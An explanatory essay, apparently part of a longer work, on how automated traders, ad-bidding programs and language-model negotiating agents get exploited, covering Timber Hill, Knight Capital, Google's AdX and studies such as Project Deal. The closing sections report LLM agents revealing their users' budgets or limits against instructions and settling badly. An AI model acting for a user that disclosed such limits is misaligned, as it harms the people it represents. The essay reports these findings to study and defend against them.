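The formula of a cryptocurrency pool is public, but nobody can profit just by pushing its price up and down. Someone who buys one ether from the pool in the earlier example for $2,222 gets the same amount back, minus fees, by selling it again. In 2007, two Norwegian day traders noticed that a stock-trading program run by Timber Hill, a unit of the American firm Interactive Brokers, lacked this protection. They could make the program raise its own prices and then buy back, for more money, the shares it had just sold them. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost far more than Timber Hill in 2012, when a fault in its software sent millions of orders that no customer had placed.

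### How Timber Hill's program changed its quotes

Timber Hill was a market maker on the Oslo stock exchange in three shares that few people traded: Hafslund, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell. Its program usually kept one buy order and one sell order open all day to earn the spread between them. The Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the final judgment in the case, explains that the program moved both prices after every trade, however small, even if most of the shares on offer were still unsold. Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, who did not know each other, each spotted the pattern by watching orders and trades. Information Age quotes Larsen: "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves."

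A market maker has more reason to raise its prices after a large purchase than after a small one, but Timber Hill's program ignored the difference.

The traders first bought a fairly large block of shares at the normal price. They then made a series of small purchases, and after each one the program withdrew its remaining shares and raised both its buying and selling prices. When the buying price was high enough, they sold everything back to it. Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 100, offers to trade up to 1,000 shares at a time, and moves both prices by half a krone after every trade.

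| Trade | Price per share | Trader pays or receives | Program then buys and sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 | 100.00 | Pays 100,000 | 99.50 and 100.50 |
| Buy 10, five times | 100.50, rising to 102.50 | Pays 5,075 | 102.00 and 103.00 |
| Sell 1,000 | 102.00 | Receives 102,000 | 101.50 and 102.50 |
| Sell 50 | 101.50 | Receives 5,075 | 101.00 and 102.00 |

The trader ends with no shares and a profit of 2,000 kroner. Each purchase of 10 shares adds 500 kroner to what the program will pay for the block. If all the trades were the same size, the trader would lose half a krone per share, because each sale would undo the effect of one purchase. The trick also fails if the program moves its prices in proportion to the number of shares traded, say by half a krone per 1,000. The trader would then lose about 550 kroner on the trades in the table.

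Larsen and Veiby also did the reverse, selling a block, pushing the price down with small sales and buying the shares back. They had to finish within a few minutes, before someone else's order broke the pattern, and they sometimes lost money. Between November 2007 and March 2008, Veiby made 243,000 kroner in the 42 cases that prosecutors later listed, and Larsen made 156,442 kroner in 30. That was roughly $45,000 and $30,000 before commission, or about $1,000 per case. Neither needed to know anything special about the three companies, because they understood the program well enough to make its prices wrong without waiting for news.

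### The criminal case

The exchange's monitoring system raised several alarms, and on March 14, 2008, the exchange halted trading in Odfjell because the price was swinging so much. Prosecutors charged both men with market manipulation, which under Norwegian law includes trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and trades that secure an artificial price. In October 2010, a district court gave Veiby a 120-day suspended sentence and Larsen a 90-day one, and ordered them to give up 165,000 and 105,000 kroner respectively. According to *Robotsaken* (Kjøde, 2010), the court reasoned that the men knew they were dealing with a machine and made the small trades only to provoke a reaction from it. An appeals court acquitted them a year later, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal three to two on May 2, 2012.

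All five judges agreed that the wording of the law covered what the men had done. The small purchases gave a false impression of demand for the shares, and the resulting prices did not reflect ordinary supply and demand. These prices lasted only minutes, but that did not help the traders, because the European Union's highest court had ruled in 2011 that a price could be artificial even if it lasted one second.

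The majority acquitted them under a general exception in Norwegian criminal law for conduct that fits a statute's wording but that legislators did not mean to punish. Expert witnesses and other market participants had described the method as generally accepted. The men had traded openly and given no false information, and they were too small as traders to do the market much harm. They had also helped remove an inefficiency, because Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, added that a firm may sensibly leave a flaw in its program if fixing it would cost more than the flaw does. She was wary of using criminal penalties to stop other investors from adapting to such a program, but admitted she had reached her conclusion with some doubt.

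Judge Tønder, in dissent, pointed out that the men had exploited the flaw for months instead of reporting it, which weakens the argument that they were helping the market. He also rejected the comparison with outwitting a bad trader, because a person who traded like Timber Hill's program would soon notice the losses and stop, whereas the program continued until someone responsible for it intervened. Timber Hill may not have been the only firm affected. The head of derivatives at a Norwegian bank had contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's products.

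The ruling did not make it generally legal to manipulate a market through a program. In *Robotsaken*, a presentation by the prosecutor, Knudsen (2012) stresses that the outcome depends on the circumstances and raises the possibility of penalties outside criminal law. Still, a firm that runs a predictable program can't count on the courts to protect it.

### Knight Capital's order router

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to a part of the router called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this count to another part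 of the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code to handle a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked the work. When the program started on August 1, orders that reached that server turned on Power Peg, which kept trading because its count no longer worked.

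Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Closing these positions cost Knight more than $460 million, or about 7% of their combined value.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. From about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but it was not connected to anything that could stop the router. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on Power Peg there too.

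Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, accepted a censure and had to hire an independent consultant. According to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*, the case was the SEC's first under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### How much of each loss was adverse selection

Timber Hill's loss fits the definition of adverse selection well. Its program would have earned its spread if only ordinary investors had accepted its offers, but it lost money trading with Larsen and Veiby, who had learned its rule.

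Knight would have lost a great deal even if nobody had understood what its router was doing. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%. Suppose its orders push a share from $20 to $22, it pays $21 on average, and the price returns to $20 when the orders stop. Knight loses $1 per share, even if every seller placed an order the night before and never changed it. Other people buying at the same time also paid the higher price, so not everyone else gained.

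Some of Knight's loss may have come from traders who noticed a buyer that never stopped and raised their prices to exploit it. They would have profited from knowing how the agent behaved, as Larsen and Veiby did. Knight also lost money because market makers couldn't tell that its orders contained no information, so they took their usual precautions against informed buyers. The SEC doesn't divide the loss between these causes. Doing so would require examining how other firms changed their quotes during the 45 minutes.

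An earlier accident at Knight is a better example of adverse selection. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of its market-making desks kept using the test data to quote automatically on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Other traders could see the real prices and accept only the quotes that were wrong in their favor. Knight then changed the system so it stopped quoting after a trade, a crude but reasonable defense for a program that may have the wrong data.

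Larsen later profited from a similar mistake. In AmCham Norway's *Norwegian day traders cleared of wrongdoing*, he recalls buying shares cheaply because the bank UBS had forgotten to set a minimum price in one of its programs. UBS called to ask him to reverse the trade, and he refused.

### Testing a program against someone who studies it

Knight could have caught its fault without considering how an opponent might behave. The SEC suggests comparing the orders that leave the router with those that enter it, and Knight could also have made the router stop when the firm's unwanted holdings passed a limit. Neither check would have helped Timber Hill, because its program was trading as designed and held about as many shares after each of the traders' sequences as before. Replaying old orders would probably also have missed the flaw, because most of the investors who placed them were not trying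 to steer the program's prices.

A useful test therefore needs a simulated trader that earns whatever the program loses. For a rule as simple as the one in the table, the tester can try every sequence of trades. If the trader may buy or sell 10, 20 or 1,000 shares at each step, there are only 7,776 sequences of five trades. In one of them, the trader buys 1,000, 10 and 10 shares, then sells 1,000 and 20, ending with no shares and a profit of 485 kroner. If a sequence like this makes money without any news about the company, the program has a flaw.

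Keeping the rule secret is a weaker defense. Larsen and Veiby discovered it just by watching and trading, and cryptocurrency pools pass the test with a rule that anyone can read. Random price changes don't solve the problem either. If each step in the table were random but averaged half a krone, the trader would still make 2,000 kroner on average.

Timber Hill could also have checked who was profiting from its program. The exchange's records showed which brokers the orders came through, and Kjøde reports that in most of the suspicious cases three member firms accounted for 80% to 90% of trading. Repeated losses to the same broker within a few minutes would have been a clear warning. A program that bids for online advertisements needs similar checks, because sellers can learn from its bids how much it will pay.

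An agent based on a language model is harder to test. Its decisions may depend on the wording of a message as well as on prices and quantities, so nobody can try every sequence. A tester can still reward another model for finding profitable sequences, but if it finds none, that is much weaker evidence of safety than finding none after trying them all.

### Recent cases

The closest recent parallel to Timber Hill comes from Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a prediction comes true. In January 2026, a trader bought contracts on a rise in the price of XRP, a cryptocurrency, for an average of 48 cents. According to CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Trader Nets $233K Exploiting Weekend Liquidity*, the trader then bought enough XRP to push its price up before the contract settled, collected $1 per contract and sold the XRP again. This cost about $6,200, and the trader made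 $233,000 at the expense of market-making bots. The trader did the same in several quiet weekend markets. Some of the bots shut down, but others kept losing money.

As in Oslo, the trader relied on a market with few other participants and on programs that didn't account for manipulation. Unlike the Oslo traders, who changed the program's quotes, this trader changed the result of the bet. A test that looked only at trades with the bots would have missed the manipulation, because the decisive purchases took place in another market. The bots may have been conventional trading programs rather than language models.

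Trading programs are not generally easy to exploit on Polymarket. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* found that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts were bots. In Polymarket's 5- and 15-minute markets, automated accounts made more than half of the trades in data that Dune collected in February and March 2026.

Other AI trading agents have made mistakes more like Knight's. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes a bot that sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip. A clear case of a trader learning and exploiting a language-model agent's habits is harder to find, perhaps because few large firms let such agents trade alone. The professional traders interviewed in St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because an agent could go rogue.

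AI traders could also exploit other investors. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou on how well-informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. These investors react to price changes much as Timber Hill's program reacted to trades, but there are many of them, so manipulating them could be far more profitable.

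## Automated bidding for online advertisements

A program that buys online advertising bids far more often than Timber Hill's program traded. Each bid gives an exchange some information about how much the program will pay, so the program may face a minimum price just below its limit. Competing bidders may also have more information about the person who will see the ad, so the program may win mostly the views they don't want.

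### How a program buys one ad view

When someone opens a news page, the site's publisher has an advertising space to fill before the page finishes loading. Its ad server, the software that chooses the ad, requests bids from one or more exchanges. Each exchange sends advertisers' buying tools the details of the page view, including the page, the size of the space, the type of device, a rough location and often an identifier that links the view to the same person's visits to other sites. Each tool estimates the view's value to the advertisers it represents and replies with a bid, usually within about a tenth of a second. The exchange picks a winning bid, and the ad server compares it with any other offers before choosing the ad to show.

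Bidders usually state prices per thousand views. If one viewer in 10,000 buys something and each sale brings a profit of $50, a view is worth half a cent, or $5 per thousand. The prices below are all per thousand views.

Google has a leading product at every stage. Small advertisers mostly use its buying tool AdWords, now called Google Ads, and large ones use DV360. Its exchange is AdX, and its ad server for publishers is DFP. Google therefore acts for both the buyer and the seller of many ad views, and also runs the auction between them.

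### The views that informed bidders leave

Some advertisers can judge the value of an individual view much better than others. Arnosti, Beck and Milgrom (2016), in *Adverse Selection and Auction Design for Internet Display Advertising*, call these better-informed buyers performance advertisers. They want an immediate click or purchase and can measure whether they got one, such as a shoe shop that recognizes someone who left a pair of boots in its online basket yesterday. Brand advertisers want a large audience to remember their name. They buy views in bulk and can't tell what any one view is worth. In slides about the paper, Arnosti and colleagues give the examples of Ford advertising a weekend sale and Disney advertising a new film.

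Suppose a car maker competes with two performance advertisers for four equally common kinds of ad view. A good view is worth $7.50 to the car maker and a poor one $1.50. The car maker can't tell them apart, so it bids the average, $4.50, for every view. The auction is second-price, so the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

| Kind of view | Performance advertisers' bids | Worth to car maker | Winner and price |
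|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, no close match | $1.20 and $1.00 | $1.50 | Car maker, $1.20 |
| Good, no close match | $6.00 and $5.00 | $7.50 | Performance advertiser, $5.00 |
| Poor, close match for one advertiser | $4.00 and $1.00 | $1.50 | Car maker, $4.00 |
| Good, close match for one advertiser | $20.00 and $5.00 | $7.50 | Performance advertiser, $5.00 |

The car maker's estimate is right on average, but the car maker wins only poor views and pays an average of $2.60 for a view worth $1.50. If it bid $3, it would stop losing money, but it would win only the first kind of view.

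In Arnosti, Beck and Milgrom's model, a view is worth C × M to an advertiser. C is the quality of the view, which is the same for every advertiser, and M measures how well the view matches that advertiser. Performance advertisers know their own value for each view, while the brand advertiser knows only its average value across views. The brand advertiser suffers adverse selection because its rivals bid more when C is high.

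The researchers propose a "modified second bid" auction. As Arnosti and colleagues describe the rule, the highest-bidding performance advertiser wins only if its bid is a large enough multiple of the second-highest. It then pays that multiple of the second bid. Otherwise, the view goes to the brand advertiser under a contract agreed in advance. Because C raises both performance bids in the same proportion, it cancels out of their ratio:

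(C × M₁)/(C × M₂) = M₁/M₂.

The auction therefore gives the brand advertiser the same mix of good and poor views as the whole market. If the required multiple is 2, the car maker gets the first two kinds of view in the table, which are worth $4.50 to it on average. The performance advertisers get their close matches for $2 and $10. With one view of each kind, the total value to the winners rises from $29 to $33, the highest possible total.

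The exchange could instead estimate each view's quality from all the bids, but advertisers could then manipulate the estimate. An advertiser might enter several low bids under false names to make a good view look poor and win it at a lower price. Under the ratio rule, extra bids can only make it harder or more expensive for that advertiser to win.

The new auction does best when match values are "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few views are worth far more to one advertiser than to any other. Arnosti and colleagues show that in this case it captures at least 94.8% of the value that a perfectly informed exchange could achieve. They prove in their online appendix that ordinary second-price auctions cannot guarantee more than half.

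The protection depends on quality raising all the performance advertisers' values in the same proportion. If good views raised the highest bid proportionally more than the second-highest, a wide gap between the two would again signal quality, and the brand advertiser would get too many poor views. The rule also relies on bidders revealing their full value, which can hurt them when they bid on the same exchange every day.

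### Floor prices learned from past bids

In a single second-price auction, a program can safely bid its full value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Over many auctions, however, the exchange can learn from those bids how high it can set the floor price.

Suppose a program values a certain type of view at $5 and the next-highest bid is $2. The program pays $2 and gains $3. After the exchange has received thousands of $5 bids for similar views, it sets a floor of $4.80. The program still wins, but now gains only 20 cents. The exchange needs no special knowledge of the view, because a bidding program can reveal its budget through its bids, much as a negotiating agent may reveal its budget in conversation.

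Price floors are a normal way for a publisher to avoid selling too cheaply when few advertisers are interested. Suppose only one advertiser is interested, and the value it places on each view is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. If the publisher knows nothing more, its best floor is $5, which sells half the views and brings in an average of $2.50 per view offered. If it can work out the advertiser's value from past bids and set the floor just below it each time, it earns an average of almost $5, and the advertiser's average gain falls from $1.25 to almost nothing.

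A program can defend itself against a floor based on its past bids by bidding less. If the floor is always 96% of its usual bid, a program that values a view at $5 but bids $2.50 will soon face a floor of $2.40 and gain $2.60 when it wins at that price. But it will lose the view whenever a rival bids between $2.50 and $5. An exchange that wants honest bids can base each bidder's floor on other bidders' history, so that bidding full value doesn't raise a bidder's own price.

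Publishers can also test how much a buyer will pay by offering the same ad view twice, with a lower minimum price the second time. In emails released as evidence, staff at Google (2017) described publishers they suspected of offering a view to AdX at a high floor and, if nobody paid, offering it again through another account with a low floor or none. A bidding program that recognized the second request as a repeat could wait for the lower price, but it would risk losing the view to another buyer.

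### How much to shade a bid

By 2019, most large exchanges had moved to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. A program that bids the full value of an ad view gains nothing by winning, so it has to shade its bid, meaning bid below that value. This differs from the correction for the winner's curse in common-value auctions, because here the view's value to the bidder is assumed to be known.

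Let v be the value of the view, b the bid and F(b) the probability that the highest rival bid is below b. The program's expected gain is

(v − b) × F(b).

A slightly higher bid wins more often but costs more in every auction the program would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

(v − b) × f(b) = F(b),

where f(b) is the rate at which the chance of winning rises with the bid. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10, F(b) is b/10 and f(b) is 1/10. For a view worth $6, the condition becomes 6 − b = b, so the best bid is $3. It wins 30% of the time and gains $3 when it does, or 90 cents per auction on average. Bids of $2 and $4 would both earn 80 cents.

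If each rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, the best bid rises to $4 against two rivals and $5 against five. With more rivals, a bidder needs less shading but a larger correction for the winner's curse.

First-price auctions don't remove the problem of learned floors. In a presentation about its new auction, Google says buyers can see the floor before they bid. If the floor is $4, the program should bid exactly $4, which still earns 80 cents on average. But if the program accepts any floor below its value, the exchange can keep raising the floor.

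### Estimating what rivals will bid

A program has to estimate F from past auctions. Some exchanges report afterwards the lowest bid that would have won, which makes this fairly easy. Others report only whether the bid won, so the program has to try different bids on similar views. Suppose it wins 200 of 1,000 auctions at $2, 300 of 1,000 at $3 and 400 of 1,000 at $4. If each view is worth $6, its average gains per auction are 80, 90 and 80 cents, so $3 is the best of these bids.

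The program should choose the test bids at random. It normally bids more for views that look valuable, and its rivals often want the same ones, so records of its normal bidding would make high bids seem less effective than they are. Because there are too many kinds of view to test separately, programs use statistical models to predict the chance of winning from details such as the site, device and time of day.

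Bidders took time to learn to shade their bids, or bid less than an ad is worth to them, in first-price auctions. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021) compares publishers that switched to first-price auctions at different times. Prices per ad sold immediately rose by 35% to 75%, which suggests that many bidders did not shade their bids enough. After later switches, the increase faded as bidders adjusted.

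*An Efficient Deep Distribution Network for Bid Shading in First-Price Auctions* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a bid-shading program on live auctions at Verizon Media. The program uses a neural network to predict the full range of likely winning prices for each ad view, and chooses the bid with the highest expected gain. Advertisers' return on spending improved by 2.4% in campaigns that paid by the view or click, and by 8.6% in those that paid for actions such as purchases. The company was testing its own product, but even modest gains matter because the system handles hundreds of billions of requests a day.

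### Why shading doesn't correct for poor views

The formula uses the same v whether or not the bid wins. Suppose half the views are good and worth $10, and half are poor and worth $2, so the average is still $6. Better-informed rivals can tell which is which. Their highest bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $5 to $10 for a good view and from $0 to $5 for a poor one. Across all views, their highest bid is still spread evenly from $0 to $10, so the program again bids $3.

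The bidding agent wins 30% of the auctions, as it predicted, but every view it wins is poor, so it loses $1 on each instead of gaining the expected $3. The best bid is $1, which wins 10% of the auctions and gains $1 per view won.

The program has to replace v with the average value of the views it would win at each bid. A better estimate of F wouldn't help, because F was already right. A performance advertiser can learn that value by measuring sales. It would find that the views it was buying were worth $2, and for that value the same formula gives the right bid of $1. A brand advertiser may never find out, because its reports will show only that it is buying views for half of what it thinks they are worth.

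### How Google's exchange set prices and fees

In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal district court in eastern Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publishers' ad servers and for ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied its ad exchange, AdX, to its ad server, DFP. She rejected a claim about networks for buying ads. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026), she also found that Google's auction policies favored its own business and helped it overcharge publishers.

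One of these policies, called Last Look, let AdX see the best price that other exchanges had offered and win by slightly beating it. This exposed bidders on those exchanges to adverse selection. A bidder who offered $2 won only when AdX's bidders, who in effect could respond to that offer, were unwilling to pay more.

AdX also changed its fee to win particular auctions. It normally kept 20% of each sale. In an example from Google's internal documents, a $2 bid therefore left the publisher $1.60, below the $1.80 floor. If AdX cut its fee to 10%, the publisher would get $1.80 and the bid would meet the floor. Google expected such changes to bring in about $128 million while AdX still kept 19% overall.

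AdExchanger's *DOJ vs Google your day three download* reports that AdX could lower its fee in one auction and make up the difference by taking a larger share in another. In an August 2017 email, the Google engineer Martin Pál wrote that this program let AdX "pay high and win" when its rival AppNexus bid high and "pay low when AppNexus bids low". A later version used machine learning to decide whether to take the usual 20% or nothing. A similar program, Project Bernanke, varied the additional share that AdWords took from its advertisers' bids, normally 14%. PubMatic, a rival exchange, alleges in its *Amended Complaint* (2026) that Bernanke harmed it.

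Google's reserve price optimization (RPO) program used data from past auctions to raise floors on AdX automatically. Department of Justice slides show RPO as part of DFP's final auction logic, the code that decides which ad wins. In a separate lawsuit, Texas and other states allege that RPO used individual buyers' past bids to set floors for those same buyers, as in the $4.80 example. A floor based on many buyers' bids would harm an honest bidder less, so the cost to advertisers depends on how closely RPO tied each buyer's floor to that buyer's own past bids.

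### Project Poirot

Some exchanges said they ran second-price auctions but charged more when an advertiser bid more, for instance by raising the floor. Google responded with Project Poirot, which lowered DV360's bids on such exchanges. The 2025 ruling dates it to 2017, though AdExchanger says 2016.

Poirot tested whether lower bids left advertisers better off, which never happens in a true second-price auction. The program in the earlier example pays $2 whether it bids $5 or $4, and if it bids less than $2 it loses a view worth more than that. If bidding less helps, the price must depend on the advertiser's own bid.

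According to a Google design document, Poirot ran background experiments with different bid reductions. For each combination of advertiser, exchange and bid range, it estimated the surplus (the value of the views minus their cost) and used the reduction that produced the largest one. Poirot faced the same trade-off as the shading formula, but it measured the results of lower bids instead of first estimating rivals' bids. Some exchanges had begun to report whether they ran first-price or second-price auctions, and the document proposes adding this information to the model.

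Another Google document, probably from a test of Poirot, compares lowered bids with ordinary ones. On outside exchanges, the lowered bids won 15% fewer views and cost advertisers 20.5% less, so each view cost about 6.5% less. In the document's two sets of overall results, the value of the views fell by 2.7% and 1.2%, but surplus rose by 2.4% and 1.1%, respectively. Advertisers therefore benefited slightly, while payments to the outside exchanges fell by 21%.

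The rival exchange OpenX alleges in its complaint (OpenX, 2025) that Poirot did not target AdX, even though RPO was adjusting floors there. If that is true, DV360 protected advertisers from other companies' exchanges but not from Google's own. Running the same experiments on AdX would have shown whether prices there also rose with the bid, but Google had little reason to act on the results because lower bids on AdX would have reduced its own income.

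### The 2026 remedies

On September 2, 2026, Brinkema decided that Google could keep both AdX and DFP. According to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*, she called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed". *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she also declined to require Google to publish the code for DFP's auction logic. Publishing it would have let outsiders check how programs such as RPO affect the price.

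Google must instead make AdX and DFP work with Prebid, open-source software that collects bids from many exchanges, and AdX must send bids to rival ad servers. The Department of Justice (2026) says that Google has also agreed to disclose how its auctions work and to stop AdWords from bidding in a discriminatory way. Montoya explains that AdWords may not steer bids to Google's exchange and ad server unless advertisers' instructions about their return on investment require it.

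These rules will last six years, although the government asked for 15. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee them. DV360, the tool that used Poirot, is exempt from the orders to share data and work with rival products, so advertisers may still need to test for themselves whether a buying tool treats every exchange alike. They could lower a random sample of their bids on each exchange, including the tool owner's own exchange, and check whether prices fall.

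The September decision called for a final judgment within 30 days. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department called the outcome a substantial win but did not rule out an appeal. The European Commission has taken a stricter position on the same conduct. It believes that only the sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026).

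## Negotiation between buying and selling agents

An advertising exchange can learn what a bidding program will pay only by studying its bids. A buying agent based on a language model negotiates in words, so it can also reveal its limit in a single sentence. Even if it keeps the limit secret, the seller's agent may be better at haggling.

### Anthropic's office market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let the company's Claude language models buy and sell belongings on their behalf for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and bargained on Slack, the office messaging service, without consulting the employees again. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth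 just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once and didn't tell participants how they differed. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant's agent was equally likely to use Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

Among the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku.

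Opus sellers received an average price of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap probably overstates the cost of a weak buying agent, because the two averages cover different sets of items. The $2.45 figure is a better estimate, though it may still be somewhat too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

Participants didn't seem to notice any of this. They rated each deal on a seven-point scale that ran from unfair to one side to unfair to the other, and gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. If the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, some unfairness could cancel out in the averages, since a strong agent pushes prices up when it sells and down when it buys. But another question gave a similar result. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their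 Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance.

Instructing agents to bargain hard made no clear difference either. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices.

Project Deal measured a difference in the agents' negotiating skill, not in their information about the goods. Both models worked from the same interview with the bike's owner, so the agent that sold the bike for $38 had as much information about it as the one that sold it for $65. A buyer with a weak agent overpays somewhat for good and bad items alike, whereas a buyer facing adverse selection ends up with the bad ones.

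### Whether the stronger model always wins

An earlier experiment found that weak sellers lost more than weak buyers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, from electronics to houses. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest negotiators. Compared with the price it reached when negotiating with itself, weaker models paid 1% to 2% more when they bought from it and received 7% to 14% less when they sold to it. The average deal in this comparison was worth about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect house sales.

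Some companies already let AI agents negotiate supply contracts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports an experiment with 9,840 such negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer and seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether customer demand would be high or low.

When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 negotiated with itself, the buyer got 37.9% of the combined profit. When the weaker GPT-5-mini did so, the buyer got 41.9%. It looks as if the more capable buyer conceded more, but the seller was more capable too. Mixed pairings separate the two effects:

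| Buyer | Buyer's share against GPT-5.2 | Buyer's share against GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 is the better buyer against either seller and the better seller against either buyer, so within one company's range of models, the stronger model does better.

The pattern does not hold between companies. Finding a profitable contract and claiming a large share of the profit appear to be different skills. When it negotiated with itself, Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, was about as good as its rivals at finding contracts with a high combined profit. But when it sold to the other companies' best models, it kept only 27% of the combined profit, while GPT-5.2 kept 43% and Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48%. Gemini opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the profit for itself, whereas Qwen tended to only add a margin to its costs.

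The relative harm from delay affected how the agents split the profit more than the choice of model did. Both agents' prompts included how much each side would lose from delay. In the OpenAI pairings, buyers got about 67% of the profit when delay hurt the seller more and about 26% when it hurt the buyer more. A user's deadline may therefore be as sensitive as their budget, although Liang and Xu didn't test agents that kept their deadlines secret.

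### What a buyer's limit is worth to a seller

A seller who learns a buyer's reservation price can earn more without bargaining any better. Suppose an item costs the seller $400, buyers' limits are equally likely to be anywhere from $500 to $1,000, and the seller makes each buyer one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the seller knows nothing more, its best price is $700. Three buyers in five accept, and the seller earns an average of $180 per buyer. If it knows each buyer's limit, it can charge just below that, sell to everyone and earn an average of almost $350 per buyer.

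Of the extra $170, $90 comes from buyers who would have paid $700 and now pay up to $1,000. The other $80 comes from buyers with limits below $700, who would not otherwise have bought. Those buyers lose nothing by revealing their limits. But a seller can't simply trust a buyer's claim to have a low limit, because buyers with higher limits have good reason to make the same claim.

### Agents that settle early or reveal their limits

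A large budget can hurt a buyer even if the seller never learns of it. Zhu and colleagues told their buying agents to get the lowest price they could and varied the budget from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price. When the budget was at or above the retail price, agents tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget. Agents with larger budgets got smaller discounts, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels.

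Part of that gap is unavoidable. An agent with $850 to spend on a $1,000 product has to get a discount of at least 15% or buy nothing, however badly it bargains. Comparing budgets of 100% and 120% of the retail price would be a fairer test, because both let the agent pay full price.

Some agents with the largest budget paid more than the retail price. Zhu and colleagues found that this often happened after the seller had asked early on how much the buyer could spend. Many buyers answered, despite an instruction not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The seller then moved its price towards that figure, and the buyer accepted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way.

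Some newer models still often reveal the user's limit. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and sales for a simulated user. Depending on the model, the agent told the other side the user's limit in 2% to 80% of cases. In one case, the user would accept a credit of at least $145 on an internet bill. The agent asked for $165 but threatened a formal complaint if the credit was below $145, and the user got $145.

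The internet company in this test is a script that detects the agent's limit, offers exactly that amount, and then doesn't change its offer. A simple rule-based agent that did not reveal its limit got 70% of the available gain on average. With one added sentence stating the limit, the same agent got nothing. This result follows directly from how Liu wrote the script, so it shows the worst case, not what a typical seller would achieve.

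Selling agents reveal their limits too. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) simulated a house sale in which the buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. The median price between human negotiators was $230,000. Sellers based on GPT-4.1-mini often disclosed their minimum early, against instructions, and their median price was exactly that minimum. But sellers based on GPT-4o-mini did just as badly without this tendency, so disclosure can't be the only cause. The paper also concludes that better models don't negotiate better, but its evidence is weak because each model negotiated only with itself, which can't show which model is stronger.

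### How well sellers use what they learn

Language-model sellers have so far exploited buyers' secrets less reliably than Liu's script did. In the grocery experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the informed side ended up with the smaller share. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-R1 in negotiations over several terms, such as the down payment, the trade-in allowance and accessories. When the seller had extra information, the buyer gained and the seller lost or failed to benefit. The agents often proposed exchanges that made sense individually but undid each other. One buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller answered with free accessories and an allowance of $5,000.

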